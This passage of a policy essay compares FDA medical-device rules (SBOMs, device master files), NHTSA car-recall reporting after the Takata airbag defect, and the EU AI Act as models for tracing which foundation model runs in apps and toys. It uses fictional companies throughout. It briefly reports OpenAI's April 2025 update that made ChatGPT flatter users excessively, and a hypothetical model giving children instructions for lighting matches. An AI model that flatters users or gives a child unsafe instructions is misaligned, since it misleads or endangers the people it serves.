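In most of the US economy, a company has to provide a list of its product's software components, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), only if a buyer insists on one. Medical devices are an exception, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse an internet-capable device if its maker doesn't supply an SBOM. The FDA also has a much older system of confidential files, which lets a supplier describe a component to the agency but not to the company that buys it. In August 2026, the agency asked whether foundation model developers should use this system too.

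### The barcode and the parts list

An infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, carries a unique device identifier on its label, usually as a barcode. The first part identifies the manufacturer and the version or model of the pump. Anyone can look up this part in a public FDA database. The second part can include a lot number, a serial number and an expiry date. If the manufacturer recalls a lot, a hospital that has scanned its pumps into its records can find the affected ones quickly.

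The identifier doesn't show what is inside the pump. Manufacturers must issue a new identifier for each new version or model, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes, but they have considerable freedom to decide how much a device can change before it counts as new.

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must give the FDA a parts list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, along with a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale. Patients will almost never see the SBOM. The law doesn't require manufacturers to give it to hospitals, although the FDA encourages them to and a hospital can make it a condition of purchase.

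The Log4j flaw became public a year before Congress passed section 524B. A hospital could use barcodes to count its pumps of a particular model, but not to learn whether their software contained Log4j. A hospital that also has SBOMs can look up which models contain the faulty library and then use the barcodes to find those pumps. This still won't work for much of its older equipment, because section 524B applies only to new applications and hospitals often keep devices for a decade or more.

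Congress wrote section 524B for ordinary software, and the section doesn't mention AI models. An open-weight model installed on the pump would probably belong in the SBOM, but if the pump sent questions to a model on a developer's servers, the manufacturer could argue that the model isn't a component of the device.

### Counting devices with foundation models

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI and publishes a list of them. It plans to tag those that contain foundation models. Hospitals could then see from the tag that a device contains such a model, but not necessarily which one.

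The tagging was still a plan in May 2026, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) (SaMD is software as a medical device). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, did its own count and found 14 devices, which it sorted into three tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Devices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public summary uses the phrase "foundation model" | 2 | Aidoc's tool for flagging urgent findings on body scans |
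| 2 | The summary names a related technique, such as a transformer or self-supervised learning | 4 | Apple's high blood pressure notification |
| 3 | Innolitics inferred it from publicity, research papers or the range of things the device can do | 8 | Tempus's software for reading heart traces |

Innolitics inferred more than half of the total, and some of its inferences are weak. It counts Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, but says in the same article that the product predates Paige's foundation model and runs on an older design. The second tier isn't conclusive either, because a company can train a transformer, which is a type of neural network, for a single narrow task. Of the eight inferred devices, Aidoc's rib-fracture detector has the best support, because Aidoc announced that this product was based on its foundation model.

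The list of 14 also omits an Aidoc tool for detecting tears in the aorta, although Innolitics mentions the tool and the trade press attributed it to the same model. Another omission is a product from UpDoc, a company that follows up with patients between appointments. Innolitics says in a later article, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), that the FDA cleared this product in December 2025 and that it contains a large language model.

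In September, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The reason may be that the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) counts a device as generative AI-enabled only if generative AI is "integral" to its output or functionality. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface over a fixed protocol. The FDA may not regard the conversation as integral, although a patient would probably say she had talked to an AI.

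Most devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This is easier to argue if the company describes its software as "deep learning", like many older products, than if it announces a new kind of model. Innolitics thinks companies avoid the term "foundation model" for this reason, and also to reveal less to competitors. It is in a good position to know, but it has an interest in making the practice look common, since its article ends with an offer to help companies "frame a foundation model architecture for substantial equivalence".

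Even when the FDA has reviewed a device, a hospital may learn little about the model from the public summary. The agency's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* contains a sample public summary with a model card, where manufacturers could name the base model in one line.

Aidoc built the foundation model its devices use, and most of the other companies on the list seem to have built their own or to be trying to. A manufacturer can answer questions about a model it built, but this is harder when it rents a general-purpose model from another company, which the FDA expects to be the usual arrangement for generative AI.

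### Testing the finished device

Suppose a company called Calder makes an app that questions patients at home after surgery and tells them whether to go back to hospital. Calder rents the app's model from Marram, the fictional developer in Fernleaf's SBOM. Giving this advice would almost certainly make the app a medical device.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't change any policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

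The agency is fairly definite that Calder would have to show that the finished app is safe and effective, with the prompts, filters and interface that patients will use. Good test results for Marram's model wouldn't be enough because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, everything Calder adds can change how the model performs. FoloToy's additions to the model in its talking bear could also change how that model performed.

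The FDA compares the testing it has in mind with a doctor's training. The first stage, similar to an exam, would put the app through a large set of test conversations with scoring rules fixed beforehand. According to Innolitics, these would check whether the app recognises emergencies and stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts. Testers would repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers changed. An app would fail if it refused too much or sent everybody to the emergency department.

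Something like supervised practice would come next. Calder might run the app on real patients' messages without showing anyone the answers, or hire actors to play patients. The riskiest products might need a clinical trial. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives two of the agency's examples. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake does less harm.

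The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a pre-launch study measures one version of a model, months before anyone uses the product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful because the FDA has offered a similar exchange before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

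### When the developer changes the model

Calder could test its app thoroughly in March, and Marram could then change the model in April. The FDA asks how a manufacturer would detect and respond to such a change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract might require Marram to keep serving a fixed snapshot and give notice before changing anything around it. One technical control, which Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024, is for manufacturers to rerun a performance test every night.

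A nightly test would catch a large change sooner than a small one. Suppose Calder's app misses 2% of emergencies, and an unannounced update raises this to 5%. If Calder tests the app each night on 200 new conversations describing emergencies, the app would miss an average of 4 before the update and 10 after it. If Calder investigates whenever there are 11 or more misses, it would have a false alarm on about 0.25% of nights before the update, or roughly one a year, assuming misses follow a binomial distribution. After the update, the chance of an alarm is about 42% each night, and the chance of at least one within three nights is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%.

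That is fast enough to be useful, though some patients would already have received bad advice. Smaller changes are much harder to spot. If the miss rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%, the alarm would go off on about 1.3% of nights, so Calder would wait 80 nights on average. Calder would also catch only the kinds of failure it had thought to test for, and OpenAI had not thought to test for flattery in April 2025.

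Once Calder knew about a change, it would have to work out whether it needed the FDA's permission to keep selling the app. The agency already accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes certain changes and gets them approved in advance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that these plans suit changes a manufacturer can specify, but Calder may not know what Marram will change next. Lenz sees a related gap in the FDA's quality rules, which require a manufacturer to recheck a device when it changes the design. The model might drift or change without Calder changing the design.

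### How a master file works

Calder may also need facts that Marram won't share, such as where the training data came from. The FDA's device master files exist for this kind of problem. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares them to an arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to a drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

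FDA's *Device Master Files* sets out the procedure for existing files. Applied to Marram and Calder, it would go like this:

1. Marram writes a file about its model, marks what it regards as trade secret, and submits it. The FDA doesn't prescribe the contents, but it rejects files that contain nothing substantive or confidential.
2. The FDA replies with a reference number. It doesn't approve the file and usually doesn't review it yet.
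3. Calder asks Marram for a letter of authorisation. Marram sends Calder a letter that gives the file's number, names Calder's app, and lets the FDA consult the file for that application. Marram can restrict the permission to part of the file.
4. Calder puts the letter in its own application.
5. FDA reviewers read the file alongside Calder's evidence. If the file is incomplete or wrong, Calder's application may suffer, even though Calder has never seen it.
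6. Once the FDA has used the file and approved the app, Marram can't withdraw its permission. It should warn Calder before making changes, and amend the file.

Filing is voluntary, and reviewers typically open a file only when an application refers to it, according to FDA's draft guidance *Cross-Center Master Files* (2025). FDA's centre for biological products ordinarily doesn't review amendments on their own. If the device centre did the same, Marram could amend its file in April and officials might not read the amendment until another manufacturer applied.

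Permission to use the file also doesn't guarantee that the model will stay available. Marram could retire the snapshot while Calder's approval was still valid, and Calder would have to switch to a model the FDA had never considered as part of the app.

Formlabs, which makes 3D printers, holds master files for the resins it sells to device manufacturers. A customer that wants a letter sends Formlabs its product's name, the FDA's code for that type of product and the kind of application it plans to submit, so Formlabs learns which devices those customers intend to make from the resin. OpenAI had no such record of Alilo, the maker of the talking bunny.

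These records reach different people:

| Record | FDA | Device maker | Hospital | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | The part that gives the model of device |
| SBOM | Yes | Yes | If the maker shares it | Rarely |
| Public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's master file | Yes | Only if the supplier shares it | No | Only parts that aren't confidential |

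People can request master files under freedom of information law, but the FDA withholds trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The system neither requires Calder to tell its patients that it uses Marram's model nor prevents it from doing so.

### Would model developers file?

Hall Render and Innolitics report that the FDA's list of possible contents for a foundation model file includes the model's architecture, training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and guardrails. The developer could also say what notice it gives before updates and whether it keeps auditable logs. The FDA wouldn't be approving the model for medical use, and Calder would still have to prove its own app was safe.

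A master file would save work when several manufacturers use the same model, because Marram would only have to describe it once. Each letter also links a numbered file to a named device, so if Marram found a serious flaw, the FDA could use the letters to contact every manufacturer that had relied on the file. This would work well only if the file separated the versions of the model and each letter included the version its device used.

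Developers may not bother to submit a file. The FDA writes of their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Formlabs sells resins specifically for medical use, so its files help it win customers. For a company like OpenAI, medical devices are probably a small part of the business, and a detailed account of its training data could be valuable to a competitor or a plaintiff if it leaked. Innolitics thinks that filing could give a developer an edge with device makers. That seems plausible if FDA reviewers start asking hard questions about models without a file, since manufacturers would then prefer models that have one. If applications succeed just as easily without a file, few developers will submit one.

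### The comments

More than 500 comments had come in, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff. The deadline for comments was 19 October. The number of comments suggests that many people expect the FDA to act, though it is little help in judging which side had the better arguments.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This is convincing when one company builds both the model and the device, but less so for Calder, which would be responsible for the app and yet might know less about the model than the FDA's reviewers did. A master file would help the reviewers but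 not Calder, unless Marram also agreed to share information with its customer.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device manufacturers and model developers, asks for tests tied to specific tasks instead of broad claims about "competency", and for clearer criteria for judging a product's risk. It also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA had suggested doing so in some cases because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber would consider every step from answer to action, including whether a qualified person checks the answer first. For Calder's app the two approaches might give the same result, because a patient who is told to stay at home may not have anyone to check with.

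The FDA has not settled the matter since. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described a policy that the agency planned to develop. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came several years later.

### Apps that nobody approves first

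This system depends on companies needing the FDA's permission to sell. The FDA opens Marram's file because Calder's application refers to it, and Marram writes the file to attract customers like Calder. Fernleaf doesn't need permission to sell a homework app, so if Marram submitted a master file to a consumer regulator under the same rules, no application would refer to it and the regulator would probably never read it.

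The FDA's roughly 1,500 AI devices accumulated over decades, whereas China's much lighter review let officials register hundreds of apps in four months. A US regulator that tested every consumer app the way the FDA proposes to test Calder's would need far more staff or would delay many harmless products.

Consumer apps also change faster than traditional devices. A manufacturer may sell the same infusion pump for years, while the model behind an app can change several times in six months. But this difference disappears when a device runs on a rented model, so Calder's app could change as often as Fernleaf's. The FDA is still asking how to handle such frequent changes and has no answer yet for consumer regulators to copy.

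The line between medical and wellness products is also blurry. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness advice, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The FDA doesn't regulate general chatbots, although one study found that nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for their mental health. If a declaration were required only for medical products, many companies would avoid it by describing their products as wellness or educational tools.

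The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets some companies offer digital health products without prior authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

A consumer regulator could drop the application and read a supplier's confidential file only after complaints, so no official would have to read anything before an app went on sale. Marram would lodge one file for each version of its model, and Fernleaf would give the regulator the file's number and a letter from Marram. If several children's products then gave the same kind of dangerous answer, the regulator could see which of them relied on the same file, open it, and check whether Marram already knew about the failure. Filing would have to be compulsory for developers whose models go into consumer products, because a company that doesn't need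 approval has little reason to file voluntarily. This would be little work for Fernleaf, which would only have to ask for a letter and keep its version up to date, and Marram would write the same file however many apps used its model.

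## Car recalls: tracing a supplier's faulty part

American carmakers don't have to tell buyers, or the government, who made each part of a new car. Once a carmaker decides that a part has a safety defect, it has five working days to start reporting what the part is, who made it and which cars contain it. The rules are in Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them.

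### One part, several reports

Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a carmaker is responsible for a safety defect in any original equipment, meaning any part, except the tyres, that was in the car when its first buyer took delivery. The carmaker can't send the owner to the supplier instead. By the same logic, FoloToy would be responsible for the model in its talking bear.

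If only one carmaker uses the faulty part, a report from either the carmaker or the supplier is enough. If several use it, the supplier must report the part and each carmaker must report its own vehicles. For imports, a report from either the foreign manufacturer or the importer is enough.

The carmaker identifies the component, its manufacturer and its country of origin, which NHTSA (2009) added to the requirements. If the carmaker doesn't know who made the part, it names the company it got the part from. If it doesn't know the country, it has to find out and file a supplement. The supplier lists every manufacturer that bought the component. NHTSA therefore learns of the same sales from both the carmaker and the supplier, and can notice if a carmaker on the supplier's list hasn't reported.

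The carmaker then notifies owners, whom it finds mostly through state registration records. For five years it keeps a list of the affected cars by vehicle identification number (VIN), showing which ones it has repaired. NHTSA (2013) also made larger carmakers offer a free online search, where anyone can enter a VIN to see which recall repairs the car still needs. They must update the search at least weekly and include recalls from the past 15 years.

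### Takata's inflators

An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate, which heat and humidity can degrade over the years. A degraded inflator can burst and fire metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles* lists 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the United States.

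Honda says its first recalls of these inflators took place between 2008 and 2011. By November 2014, ten carmakers had recalled about 8 million cars and repaired 6% of them, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014).

Takata sharply widened the recalls on 18 May 2015. One of Takata's reports that day covered 17.6 million driver's-side inflators, by NHTSA's count. Takata's *Defect Information Report* (2015) extended that recall to every year of production, including cars carmakers had already repaired. Two other reports covered 7.7 million and 3.3 million passenger inflators, many already under recall.

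The total kept rising. The 2017 figures below come from NHTSA's *The State of the Takata Recalls* (2017), and the later ones come from the agency's history of the recalls.

| Date | Inflators under recall | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 46 million | 34 million |
| 2018 | 50 million | 37 million |
| 2019 | 56 million | 41.6 million |
| 2020 | 61 million | "tens of millions" |
| February 2021 | 67 million | "tens of millions" |

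The recalls eventually involved 19 vehicle manufacturers. Most of the growth in the table was planned. Takata had agreed to report further groups of inflators on a schedule, and NHTSA wanted carmakers to use the available replacement parts on the riskiest cars first. In December 2016, the agency already expected the total to reach about 69 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016).

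The recalls had grown earlier for a different reason, which was that the companies didn't yet know which inflators were dangerous and so recalled one group of cars after another. They could not have learned this from better lists of parts.

The recalls still aren't over. In November 2026 Honda recalled 810,592 cars in the United States and Toyota recalled 790,000 worldwide, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). These inflators contain a drying agent, which was missing from all the inflators involved in the 28 deaths. None of them has ruptured in use, but tests and simulations showed early signs of decay. (The same article says that carmakers had recalled 67 million *vehicles* in the United States. NHTSA's 67 million counts air bags, and some cars have two.)

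### Finding the cars, then the owners

Takata (2015) said in its report on the 7.7 million passenger inflators that it knew how many it had sold to each carmaker, but those figures did not show which cars contained them. A 2019 recall record, *Takata (tk Global, Llc)*, describes the company as still working with carmakers to identify the vehicles containing another 1.5 million inflators.

The carmakers could usually fill this gap from their own records, with some margin for error. Honda noted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-026* that Takata suspected inflators of an older type made up to 31 August 1999. Honda recalled cars built up to the end of that year, in case some of those inflators had been installed later.

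Repairs made tracing harder, because a car's build date doesn't show which parts a mechanic fitted later. For its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-501*, Honda searched dealers' warranty claims, repair orders and parts records to find cars that had received a particular replacement inflator. In another 2019 recall, Honda recalled about 1.1 million cars because the Takata inflators installed as replacements had manufacturing faults of their own. A product maker that replaces a faulty foundation model with a newer one from the same developer runs a similar risk.

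Getting owners to bring in their cars took much longer. At the end of 2016, eight years after Honda's first recall, carmakers had replaced only 18% of the inflators that NHTSA expected them to recall. None of the 12 manufacturers with cars in the three most urgent groups met the agency's end-of-2017 deadline. By December 2019, 11 manufacturers had completed at least 70% of the work in the first nine priority groups, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020).

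The current overall repair rate is uncertain. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that, according to NHTSA, about 98% of vehicles with Takata airbags had been repaired. At that rate, over 800,000 of the more than 41 million vehicles would still be unrepaired. The Chrysler group had about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles that month and told their owners to stop driving them.

Repair rates are worst for the oldest cars. Honda recalled 1,439,841 of its 1990s models, and NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V026* (2025) shows that 76,141, or about 5%, had been repaired after five years. Honda listed another 135,444 as unreachable and 477,339 as removed from the count. Excluding both groups raises the rate to 9%.

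Some recalled cars go unrepaired partly because carmakers lose touch with owners when cars change hands. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked states to make repairs a condition of renewing a car's registration, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). App makers can reach their users more easily. Fernleaf can show a warning to every pupil who opens its app. The maker of a talking bear may not know who has the bear, but it can at least use the internet to change how the bear behaves.

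The reporting duty begins only when a company or NHTSA decides there is a defect, so a dishonest supplier can delay the whole process. NHTSA accused Takata of "years of deception" towards the government, carmakers and the public, and imposed the largest civil penalty in the agency's history on the company.

### A defect report for a model

Fernleaf rents an imaginary model, Marram 3 Small, through a host called Northpier. In this example, a toymaker, Tansy, rents the same snapshot from Northpier for a talking bear, and Calder rents it directly from Marram for its app for surgical patients. Marram then discovers that in conversations longer than about 40 minutes, the model occasionally tells a small child how to light matches.

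If Part 573 applied to models, Marram and Fernleaf might fill in its main fields like this:

| Field | Marram | Fernleaf |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Marram 3 Small, snapshot 20260914 | Homework app, 2 October to 20 November 2026 |
| Difference from products left out | The June snapshot passed the same tests | The app used the June snapshot before 2 October |
| Component and its maker | Not applicable | Marram 3 Small, made by Marram in the US, rented from Northpier |
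| Buyers of the component | Calder, Northpier | Not applicable |
| Number affected | Two direct customers; total products **unknown** | 60,000 pupil accounts |
| Share with the defect | Every copy; about 1 in 2,000 long conversations goes wrong | Every account; no failures in 500 test conversations |
| Description and risk | May tell a small child how to light matches after about 40 minutes | The same, but the app ends sessions after 20 minutes |
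| Chronology | Complaint on 12 October, reproduced on 4 November, defect decision on 16 November | Notice from Marram on 17 November, defect decision on 18 November |
| Remedy | Corrected snapshot on 1 December; old one withdrawn on 15 December | Return to the June snapshot on 20 November |
| Notices | Letters to Calder and Northpier | Message in the app and email to parents |

Marram's first report would be due on 23 November and Fernleaf's on 25 November. Each would need only the company's name, the affected product and a description of the defect, and the company could add the rest as it confirmed it. Carmakers also submit test results when a vehicle fails a federal safety standard, but there is no such standard for foundation models, so both companies would leave those results out.

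Placing the duty on both companies also works well for foundation models. Marram has the model and can investigate the cause, while Fernleaf knows that its sessions last 20 minutes and its users are children. A regulator that heard only from Marram would not know that the bear, which has no time limit, is far more urgent than the homework app.

Product makers might find the fault first, because they receive the complaints. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Takata provided for this by requiring the company to respond when a carmaker reported a type of inflator that earlier reports had not covered.

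The list of buyers works less well, because Marram's records stop at Northpier. Tansy isn't on the list, so nobody would notice if it failed to report. Part 573 already requires equipment manufacturers to record which distributors received a defective part, and an AI version would need to require hosts to do the same for their customers. Northpier would then name Fernleaf and Tansy. The rule that a company must name its seller if it doesn't know the manufacturer would also help. Under that rule, Alilo, the maker of the talking bunny, would have had to say where it was buying access to GPT-4o mini.

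Dates would matter more for models than for cars. An inflator stays in a car until a mechanic removes it, whereas Fernleaf can change its model overnight without changing how the app looks on a pupil's phone. Fernleaf could fill in the "Product" row only because it used fixed snapshots and recorded when it switched. If it had used an alias, it would have had to get the dates from Marram.

Part 573 covers car parts such as airbag inflators, so it has no field for a safety configuration. Fernleaf would need to add its system prompt, filters and session limit.

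### When is a model defective?

A model is much harder to judge than an airbag inflator. An inflator that fires metal at a driver is defective in any car, but whether a model's answer is a defect can depend on the user. Instructions for lighting matches are appropriate for an adult with a camping stove but dangerous for a five-year-old.

Car regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem. Honda's November 2026 recall covers only cars bought or registered in 14 hot or humid states and territories, although cars elsewhere may have the same type of inflator. A regulator could similarly treat Marram 3 Small as defective in children's products that allow long conversations, but not in software for accountants.

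Carmakers can also ask NHTSA for an exemption if they think a defect makes no real difference to safety. The agency rejected a petition from General Motors in November 2020, so the company had to recall about 5.9 million vehicles, and it turned down Ford and Mazda two months later. Under a similar procedure, Fernleaf could argue that its 20-minute limit prevents the failure, but Tansy couldn't make that argument for its bear.

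Fernleaf's evidence is weaker than it looks. If 1 in 2,000 of its conversations went wrong, it would have a 78% chance of seeing no failures in 500 tests (0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). It would need about 6,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 2,000. That is feasible for an automated test, but a regulator would have to ask for it. At that rate, Tansy's bears would fail about five times a day if they had 10,000 long conversations a day, so a failure too rare to show up in a small test could still harm children every week.

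Some faults are also a matter of degree. OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users too much, but most chatbots flatter people a little, and it isn't obvious when this becomes a safety defect. Companies would file constantly if they had to report every unwelcome change in tone, but might never file if they could decide for themselves what to report.

The best approach is probably to list reportable failures in advance for each type of product. For children's products, the list might include sexual conversations and instructions for using dangerous objects. A company would have to report any listed failure that it could reproduce under normal use, even if the failure was rare. The list would miss problems nobody had thought of, so the regulator would also need NHTSA's power to declare a defect when the company disagrees.

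### Replacing the part

Marram's remedy would be much quicker than Takata's. Marram and Northpier can stop serving a snapshot in an afternoon, which forces every product that rents it to stop using it. OpenAI took about a day to finish restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, though it was helped by controlling both the model and the product.

Some car recalls are already carried out by software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla sent the update over the internet, so most owners didn't have to visit a garage. In April 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough, partly because some updated cars had since crashed. Someone still has to check that a fix works, even when nearly every product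 receives it.

Switching off a model causes problems too. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one of its Chinese models, and Calder's patients might lose an app that tells them when to go back to hospital. Marram could start with the most dangerous products, as NHTSA did when inflators were scarce. It might cut off the bears immediately and give Calder a few weeks to test the replacement. It should also keep a private copy of the old snapshot for investigators.

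None of this works for an open-weight model. If Marram had published the parameters of Marram 3 Small, it could post a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not delete the copies on other companies' servers. It might not know who had them. Other developers might also have fine-tuned the model and renamed it.

Old model files could last longer than old inflators. Cars with bad inflators are eventually scrapped, even if their owners ignore the recall letters, but a copied model doesn't wear out, and a small company could put it in a new toy ten years later.

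For open-weight models, a recall has to go through the product makers. Part 573 already puts the main responsibility on the company that sells the finished product, so carmakers still had to repair their customers' cars after Takata went bankrupt. A regulator in Washington might have little power over Moonshot in Beijing, but it could order Cursor to fix a product built on Moonshot's model.

### Before anyone finds a defect

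Manufacturers send NHTSA regular early-warning reports, under a system the agency set up in 2002, so it doesn't have to wait for them to admit to a defect. The reports include claims of death, injury and property damage, numbers of consumer complaints and warranty claims, and "field reports" from people such as dealers. According to a later NHTSA notice, the agency looks for trends in this information when deciding whether to open an investigation.

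Much of the data stays secret. NHTSA promises confidential treatment in its guide for manufacturers for categories including warranty claims, consumer complaints and field reports. Carmakers argue that rivals could use the figures to study their quality and costs, and that a high number of complaints doesn't prove a defect. But outsiders can't easily check whether the agency has missed a pattern. Once a company reports a defect, the product, the fault and the proposed repair become public.

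A regulator could collect similar reports on AI products every three months, with complaints counted by model version. It could then look for clusters like the hypothetical one where six of the nine failing products ran on version A. Companies would have less reason to object to this than to a public list, since most of the information would never be made public. However, small app makers may receive very few complaints, and a child is unlikely to report that a toy bear said something strange.

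Car buyers learn little about suppliers from the label on a new car. *49 C.F.R. Part 583—Automobile Parts Content Labeling* requires carmakers to disclose how much of the car's parts content comes from the United States and Canada and how much from abroad, where the engine and transmission come from, and where the car was assembled. It doesn't require them to name the company that made the airbag inflator. The Trump administration's idea for notices about Chinese AI models is similar, since it also concerns national origin and wouldn't help much in tracing a fault.

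Toyota's latest recall includes 4Runners from the 2017 model year. People bought those cars after the Takata recalls had become national news, and the label didn't show whether the inflators came from Takata. Some buyers might have chosen another car if it had. But no one then had evidence that these particular inflators were decaying, and a list of every supplier would be too long for most buyers to read.

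Waiting for a defect before naming the supplier makes more sense for inflators than for models. Most drivers never need the inflator, and until a crash it makes no difference to them who supplied it. A tutoring app's model writes every answer a pupil reads, so parents and schools have reasons to care which model it is even if it never has a reportable defect. A system like Part 573 would help them after something went wrong, but not when they were choosing an app.

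The regulator could still give parents something like the VIN search. A parent would enter the app's name and the date her child used it, and see whether the app was then running a model with a known defect. The regulator could do this without publishing which model every app uses, as long as Fernleaf had kept a dated record of its models and handed it over when Marram reported the fault.

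## European law: information for businesses and courts, little for consumers

A European who wants to know which model runs in an app or a toy can turn to four laws: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Product Liability Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Each requires companies to disclose something about what is in their products or where their customers' data goes, but most of that information goes to other companies, regulators or judges.

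### What Marram owes Fernleaf

Suppose Fernleaf sells its homework app in the EU and rents the imaginary model Marram 3 Small from its developer, Marram. The AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires Marram to keep technical documentation ready for regulators who ask. Marram must also provide separate documents to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A parent can read only the summary, which won't tell her whether Fernleaf uses the model, because Marram doesn't have to list the apps built on it.

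Fernleaf is entitled to much more. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the documents for product makers must include at least, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence and limits on input size. Fernleaf had to write "unknown" beside the number of parameters in its SBOM, but in Europe it could ask Marram for the figure and for some information about where the training data came from. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so Marram might withhold some of this.

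Annex XII has no entry for the model's name or version, or for the filters its developer uses with it. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice can use a more detailed form, the *Model Documentation Form*. Dastra's copy, which is for companies' own use, has fields for a unique identifier, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and for a list of the model's public versions. According to another copy, developers are supposed to give product makers the information meant for them without waiting for a request.

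Fernleaf normally knows the model's name because it ordered the model, but it is less likely to know the version. Marram has to keep its documents up to date and make them available. Article 53 doesn't require it to alert Fernleaf when an alias starts pointing to a different model, so Fernleaf would have to keep rereading the documents.

If Marram released the model under an open-source licence and published its parameters, architecture and instructions for use, it would no longer have to give documents to regulators or product makers, though it would still have to publish a training summary. This exemption doesn't apply to models "with systemic risks", the Act's category for the most powerful ones. The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can learn by downloading the model, such as its size, but less so for test results, which aren't in the downloaded files.

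Suppliers to makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have a stricter duty. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the supplier and the product maker must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Fernleaf's app might count as high-risk if schools used it to grade pupils. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the supplier of a general-purpose model from this rule. The rule seems hard to apply to a model like Kimi K2.5, since Moonshot may not know who has downloaded it.

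The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The original dates below come from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* and the new ones from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers document their models for product makers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Product makers tell users they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
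| Product makers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| High-risk duties, including written supply agreements, for uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments therefore delayed the written agreements but not the basic documents. They also added fines for companies that break the rule on agreements.

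### Telling a child that the owl is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of products that interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the company that sells the system under its own name, so Fernleaf has to comply even though Marram trained the model.

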